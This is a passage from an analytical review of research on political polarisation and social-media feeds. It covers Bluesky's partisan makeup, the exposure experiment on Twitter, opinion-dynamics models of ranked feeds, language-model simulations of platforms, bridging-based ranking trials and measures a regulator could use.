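Quelle and Bovet's data cover all of Bluesky from its launch to May 2024, when the default feed was still chronological. They scored users by the news outlets they linked to and found 75.3% left of centre, 19.8% in the centre and 4.8% on the right. A later study, *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), put the right at 7.2%.

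They also repeated the neighbour test from the 2021 comparison on 43,000 users and found a single cluster on the centre-left, much like Reddit's in 2021. The people users replied to were slightly more left-leaning than the accounts they followed. If replies were mainly arguments with opponents, one would expect the reverse.

When Quelle and Bovet applied the same test to one issue, scoring 30,000 users by their posts on Israel and Palestine, they instead found two clusters. The larger one ranged from neutral to pro-Palestinian, and the other was small, compact and pro-Israel. A population that looks uniform on a left-right scale can still split over a question that divides the left.

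In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) studied reposts from December 2024 to May 2025, after the wave of new users that followed the US election. They used a language model to classify each user's stance on each of ten topics, based on up to ten posts per user. They then computed an index that rises as ties within opposing groups become denser relative to ties between them.

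| Topic | Majority stance | Neutral | Minority stance | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 82% opposed | 17% | 1% | 0.74 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 71% for Ukraine | 29% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Israel and Palestine | 59% for Palestine | 41% | under 0.5% | 0.95 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% in favour | 20% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Diversity programmes | 53% in favour | 27% | 20% | 0.30 |

The highest values occur on topics with almost no opposition, where a tiny minority is cut off from everybody else and most Bluesky users would never notice the separation. Salloum and colleagues checked only a sample of the model's judgements, and the model often misclassified sarcasm, which matters when the minority is one user in a hundred.

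About 21% of posts on the conflict were pro-Israel in the last month of Quelle and Bovet's data. A year later, pro-Israel users had almost disappeared from the repost network. The two findings are not strictly comparable because the first is based on posts and the second on users. The drop could also mean that newcomers far outnumbered the minority or that its members left, as in the exit cascades seen in simulations of online groups.

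Users in the Bluesky network on the Trump administration formed three separate communities, though at least 78% of the users in each opposed Trump. Salloum and colleagues leave open whether Bluesky's feeds or the users' own habits separated them.

### What Bluesky implies about ranking

Bluesky already leaned heavily to the left while its default feed was chronological, so a platform can become one-sided without a ranked feed. Most of the lean came from who joined. On such a site, ranking has few opposing posts to remove. If 5% of Bluesky's users lean right and post as often as others, hiding all their posts would cut the right-leaning share of a user's feed from 5% to zero. Moving there from a site where 40% of posts came from the right would already have cut that share by 35 points.

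X's ranking may still have helped sort users between platforms. In 2023 its ranked feed showed Democrats more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, which made individual feeds more mixed but may have led some Democrats to leave for Bluesky. Nobody has tested this. The timing of sign-ups in 2023 is at least as well explained by fees, outages and dislike of X's owner, which would drive people away whatever the feed contained.

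People who move to a one-sided platform may also keep politically mixed contacts elsewhere. Americans used 2.6 platforms on average in 2024, according to Törnberg, and somebody who posts only on Bluesky may still read relatives' posts on Facebook and watch political videos on TikTok. Measuring how far sorting narrows what people see would require following the same individuals across all the platforms they use. The studies of links and reposts look at activity platform by platform, so they probably overstate how separate users have become.

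## Whether mixing users would reduce polarisation, 2018 to 2026

People who worry about clustering usually assume that users who saw more of their opponents would disagree with them less, or at least dislike them less. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* by paying Twitter users to follow an account from the other side.

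A survey firm recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, 1,652 of them said how far they agreed with ten statements about policy. A week later the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. It retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. Of those invited, 65% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans agreed.

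On a seven-point scale, the invited Republicans ended up 0.12 points more conservative than the Republicans in the control group (p = 0.008). The invited Democrats ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. The month of contact therefore slightly widened the gap between the parties, almost entirely because of the change among Republicans. The scale measured opinions on policy, not feelings towards the other party.

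The article also gives larger estimates for people who paid more attention, up to 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets. The increase comes largely from the calculation rather than from closer attention having a bigger effect. The method attributes the whole shift among the 316 invited Republicans to those who met a given standard of attention, so a stricter standard produces a larger estimate. An average shift of 0.12 across 316 people totals about 38 points, which is 0.21 each for the 181 who followed the account throughout, or 0.72 each for the 53. The published estimates are 0.19 and 0.60. The average of 0.12, about a tenth of a standard deviation, is the safer figure.

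Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. The automated accounts retweeted prominent partisans, who are more extreme than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have reacted against elites rather than liberal arguments. They may also have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities.

Without payment, many users might ignore or remove an account from the other political side. In the field experiments of *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, automated accounts with visible political loyalties followed real users. As the title indicates, users helped sort the network by politics when they blocked accounts from the other side.

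### Evidence for and against a backlash

In a Facebook experiment by Levy, published in 2021, exposure to news from the other side reduced affective polarisation over two months. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with the Twitter result from Bail and colleagues, and notes that Levy used news outlets while they used opinion leaders. Levy also measured feelings while the Twitter experiment measured opinions, so both results could be right.

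Other evidence suggests that seeing opposing views does not always cause a backlash. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts in Facebook users' feeds by a third, the users saw more cross-cutting posts, but their attitudes did not measurably change. On X in 2023, the ranked feed showed Democrats more conservative posts, and their views barely changed.

Modellers use "repulsion" to mean moving away from a view because it is too far from one's own. Laboratory experiments by Takács, Flache and Mäs in 2016 found little sign of it. A 2025 analysis by Tang, Snijders and Flache found support for it, but in data on teenagers' taste in clothes, and the polarisation it implied for a whole population was low. Most of this evidence suggests that strong repulsion is uncommon, though messages from partisan leaders may provoke it in some people.

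### When opposing posts repel

Even if repulsion is rare, it is worth knowing what it would do to a mixed feed. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulated 200 users with opinions between −1 and +1. In the main comparison, users give 60% of their attention to a feed and the rest to people nearby. The feed has ten slots, which the platform keeps refilling in one of three ways:

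- A neutral feed ignores opinions when it picks authors.
- A similarity feed picks an author at distance Δ from the user with a probability proportional to e^(−4Δ).
- A controversy feed favours authors about 0.8 away.

A post from the feed attracts a reader whose opinion is less than 0.3 away, has no effect between 0.3 and 0.9, and repels beyond that. Contact with people nearby soon gathers users into two camps near −0.6 and +0.6. These camps are 1.2 apart, so each opposing post now pushes its reader further out. A camp at distance y from the centre moves outwards at the speed

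dy/dt = 2ληp(y)y

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the feed (0.6), η is the strength of repulsion (0.4) and p(y) is the share of the feed that comes from the other camp. In a neutral feed p is one half, so at y = 0.6 the speed is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.144 per unit of time. The camps would reach the ends of the scale in about two units.

In a similarity feed, p is e^(−4.8)/(1 + e^(−4.8)), or 0.8%. The camps start to separate 60 times more slowly than in a neutral feed and would need about 850 time units to reach the ends, but the simulations ran for 80. In a controversy feed, the camps start to separate twice as fast as in a neutral feed, but once they are more than 1.6 apart, users see less of the other camp than they would in a neutral feed.

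| Feed | Posts from the other camp, camps at ±0.6 | Posts from the other camp, camps at ±0.9 | Variance of opinions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.8% | 0.07% | 0.66 |
| Controversy | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.98 |

The variance would be 1, its maximum, if half the users were at −1 and half at +1, so the neutral feed produced almost the greatest polarisation the scale allows. It also produced no clustering, because users' opinions were unrelated to whose posts they saw. In the other two feeds, the links were almost perfectly sorted by opinion. A researcher who measured only clustering would have ranked the neutral feed as the healthiest of the three.

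The similarity feed only delays the separation. In the simplified equation, the camps keep moving outwards, however slowly, as long as users see a few opposing posts.

### When contact draws people together

Araújo also ran the model without repulsion, so that users ignored opinions far from their own. In this version, mixing reduced the number of opinion clusters. When users hardly moved around and had contact only with neighbours, about seven clusters remained. When they gave 20% to 30% of their attention to randomly chosen people elsewhere, the number fell to about three and a half, because people with compatible views who lived far apart could now influence each other.

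A similarity feed left the clusters in place and made them harder for users to notice. For example, two equal camps at −0.25 and +0.25 are too far apart to influence each other, so neither a neutral nor a similarity feed would bring them together directly. But half the posts in a neutral feed would come from the other camp, compared with 12% in a similarity feed.

The ranking of the feeds therefore reverses when opposing opinions are assumed to repel people instead of attracting them. This follows almost directly from the rules, because a neutral feed always shows two equal camps plenty of each other's opinions. Araújo tried several strengths and thresholds of repulsion, and on average the neutral feed never polarised users less than the others. The differences shrank when only very distant opinions repelled users.

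None of the model's settings comes from data, and it assumes that every post shown influences its reader, whereas real users scroll past many. It also treats both parties the same, so it cannot explain why Republicans reacted in 2017 and Democrats did not. Most usefully, it suggests a test that nobody seems to have run. Researchers could measure how distant a view people will tolerate, then see whether mixing affects tolerant and intolerant users differently.

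### Reading posts for their content or for their author

People may also act on posts without changing their opinions, for example when they decide whether to join a protest. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, model users who want to do what suits their own politics and the general mood, but also want to act like everybody else. Each user i chooses an action aᵢ that minimises

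(1 − α)(aᵢ − β₁θ − β₂tᵢ)² + α × (average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over the other users j)

Here tᵢ is 0 for a left-leaning user and 1 for a right-leaning one, and θ is the total number of right-leaning posts users wrote. β₁ is the weight on the general mood, β₂ is the weight on a user's own politics, and α is the wish to conform. Polarisation is the variance of the actions.

A post gives readers evidence about the mood and a hint of its author's politics, which helps them guess what the author will do. Users don't know how the platform chose their feed, so they treat the posts they see as typical.

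The table compares three feeds, assuming three users on each side and 70% of posts matching their author's politics. Users care mainly about their own politics in the first case (α = 0.5, β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 1) and mainly about the mood in the second (α = 0.9, β₁ = 5, β₂ = 0.3). What a post reveals about its author makes up about 27% of its influence on a reader in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Chitiva and Hernández give four of the table's six values, and the other two (0.091 and 0.0002) follow from their formulas.

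| Posts each user sees, besides their own | Polarisation, own politics matters most | Polarisation, mood matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Own side's only | 0.091 | 0.429 |
| Everybody's | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| Other side's only | 0.046 | 0.511 |

In the first case, the average actions of left- and right-leaning users differ by 0.5 because of their own politics, before posts have any effect. A left-leaning user who sees only the other side's posts finds that about 70% of them lean right, assumes this is typical and moves to the right. Right-leaning users move left for the same reason, and the gap narrows to 0.41. If users see only their own side's posts, the gap widens to 0.60. With two equal and nearly uniform camps, the variance is about a quarter of the squared gap, so a gap of 0.60 gives a variance of about 0.60²/4 = 0.09.

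The six users form 15 pairs, six within a side and nine across sides. The variance in the second case is the sum of the squared distances between the users in each pair, divided by 36. When users see only the other side's posts, the average squared distance is 1.711 for a cross-side pair and 0.498 for a same-side pair, so the variance is (9 × 1.711 + 6 × 0.498)/36 = 0.511. When they see only their own side's posts, the averages are 1.715 and almost zero, so the variance is 0.429.

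All the extra polarisation is therefore within each side. Three left-leaning users who read only right-leaning authors cannot see one another's posts. If one posts that a rally will be huge and another that it will flop, the two act on different information. In an echo chamber they would have read each other's posts and acted alike.

This result is narrow. The distance between the sides is practically the same under the two feeds, so someone worried about hostility between parties would see no difference. Showing everybody every post removes almost all polarisation in the second case, so the example is evidence against replacing one side's posts with the other's, but not against mixing them. Chitiva and Hernández also compared all sixteen feeds that select posts only by the politics of author and reader, and the echo chamber polarised most in 96.3% of the 18,900 settings they tried. They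 chose the settings as a grid, which does not reflect how often real platforms resemble each case.

### Six design changes on a simulated platform

These models fix in advance how people react to each other. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used language models to generate the reactions instead. They gave each of 500 simulated users a profile based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, including age, party, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. A language model selected the action based on the user's profile and the posts on display.

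The platform has no personalised ranking, but its feed is partly algorithmic. Five of the ten posts in a timeline come from accounts the user follows, and the other five are popular posts by strangers. Users still clustered strongly by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only 8% of ties crossed party lines.

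They then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a company would probably accept.

| Change | Clustering by party | Followers of the most-followed user |
|---|---|---|
| None | E–I index −0.84 | 203 |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | Not reduced | 56 |
| Widely reposted posts shown less | No measurable effect | 132 |
| Other side's posts shown more | Little effect | 188 |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts shown more | E–I index −0.74 | 168 |
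| Follower and repost counts hidden | Almost unchanged | 190 |
| User biographies hidden | Almost unchanged | 192 |

The chronological order spread attention much more evenly but also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Showing more posts from the other side had almost no effect, because users kept engaging with posts from their own. Only promoting empathetic and reasoned posts reduced clustering, raising the share of ties across party lines from 8% to 13%. That increase is small given only five runs, and one of the five unmodified runs also reached 13%.

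Larooij and Törnberg conclude that clustering may come from the architecture of social media, because people repost what provokes them and then follow the accounts they discover through those reposts. They write that clustering arose without recommendation algorithms, but the unmodified timeline included posts selected for their popularity. The chronological version supports the claim better, because users clustered even without that selection.

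A bigger doubt is whether language models choose whom to follow the way humans do. A model given the profile of a committed Republican may act out a stereotype and follow Republicans more consistently than a real one would. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns from two other language models, but those models could share the bias. The researchers acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data and call their findings a starting point. Because the profiles never change, the simulation also cannot show whether more contact would have changed anyone's opinions.

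*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026) compared simulated users with people. It exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and tested three ways of promoting verified news. Adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human experiment, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging for simulations of what people click on. It is harder to predict whom they will follow over thousands of steps, since small errors can build up as the network grows.

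### Ranking for agreement across sides

In an approach researchers call bridging, a platform can favour posts that both sides appreciate instead of showing people more of their opponents. Suppose one post appeals to 90% of left-leaning readers and 20% of right-leaning ones, and another appeals to 60% of each. A feed that ranks posts by predicted likes would show a left-leaning user the first post, while a feed that ranks each post by the lower of its two percentages would show the second. The second post may well come from the user's own side.

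*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested two versions of this idea on real users. One ranked posts and comments by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, scored by the same kind of Google software that Larooij and Törnberg used. The other replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. Of three further groups, one got the first ranking with insults and outrage also moved down, one got posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and one got extra news from reliable outlets.

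The trial covered 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change detectably. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

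The evidence for ranking by agreement alone is weaker than the overall result. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that only two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarisation on their own. One added news, and the other combined bridging with demoting insults and outrage. Piccardi and colleagues had similarly reduced hostility by moving hostile posts down on X. The estimates for all five rankings were in the direction of lower polarisation, though, and the trial was too small to show which worked best.

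The organisers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their browser extension did not work on phones or change what politicians and publishers post. That is plausible but untested. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. Some team members are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, where most users are on the left, so a ranking will have few conservative readers' approval to draw on.

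Neither version of bridging has been tested for its effects on both clustering and attitudes. The simulation measured follow ties among users whose opinions could not change. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists mental health, affective polarisation, empathy and political knowledge among the main outcomes, and the published results add user experience and time on the platforms. None of these outcomes shows whom people follow. The team collected 196 million items that participants saw, so it could still check whether the rankings changed the political mix of their feeds.

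### What a measure of cross-cutting exposure can tell a regulator

A regulator could ask a platform to report what share of each user's feed comes from the other political side. This would show whether a new ranking has narrowed or widened the mix, but not how the change affects attitudes. Sadiq and Shukla point out that attitudes also depend on how users respond and on their networks.

A feed's share of cross-cutting posts could be misleading, because the same share can have opposite effects in the models. In Araújo's model with repulsion, a user at −0.1 whose feed is 30% right-leaning moves towards the centre if those posts are at +0.1, but further left if they are at +0.9. A report would be more useful if it also included how far the posts were from the user's position, particularly alongside a survey of how users react to distant views.

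Chitiva and Hernández propose a measure of the share of possible links between people of opposite leanings that a platform creates. Links within a side can count for less, or for nothing. If they count for nothing, a feed with only the other side's posts and a feed with everybody's posts both score 1, the maximum. Yet in the case where the mood matters most, polarisation is 0.511 under one of these feeds and 0.0002 under the other.

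Even counting links within a side does not fix this completely. In another of the paper's four-user examples, the platform shows a left-leaning user's post to one of two right-leaning readers. The score is the same whichever reader gets it, but polarisation falls by 6.7% in one case and 3.7% in the other, because the two readers already see different posts.

A designer who wants to reduce hostility therefore has to measure it, by randomly assigning users to the new ranking and asking how they feel about the other party before and after. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this from outside the platforms. A company could do it with far more users, include people on phones, and also record changes in whom people follow.
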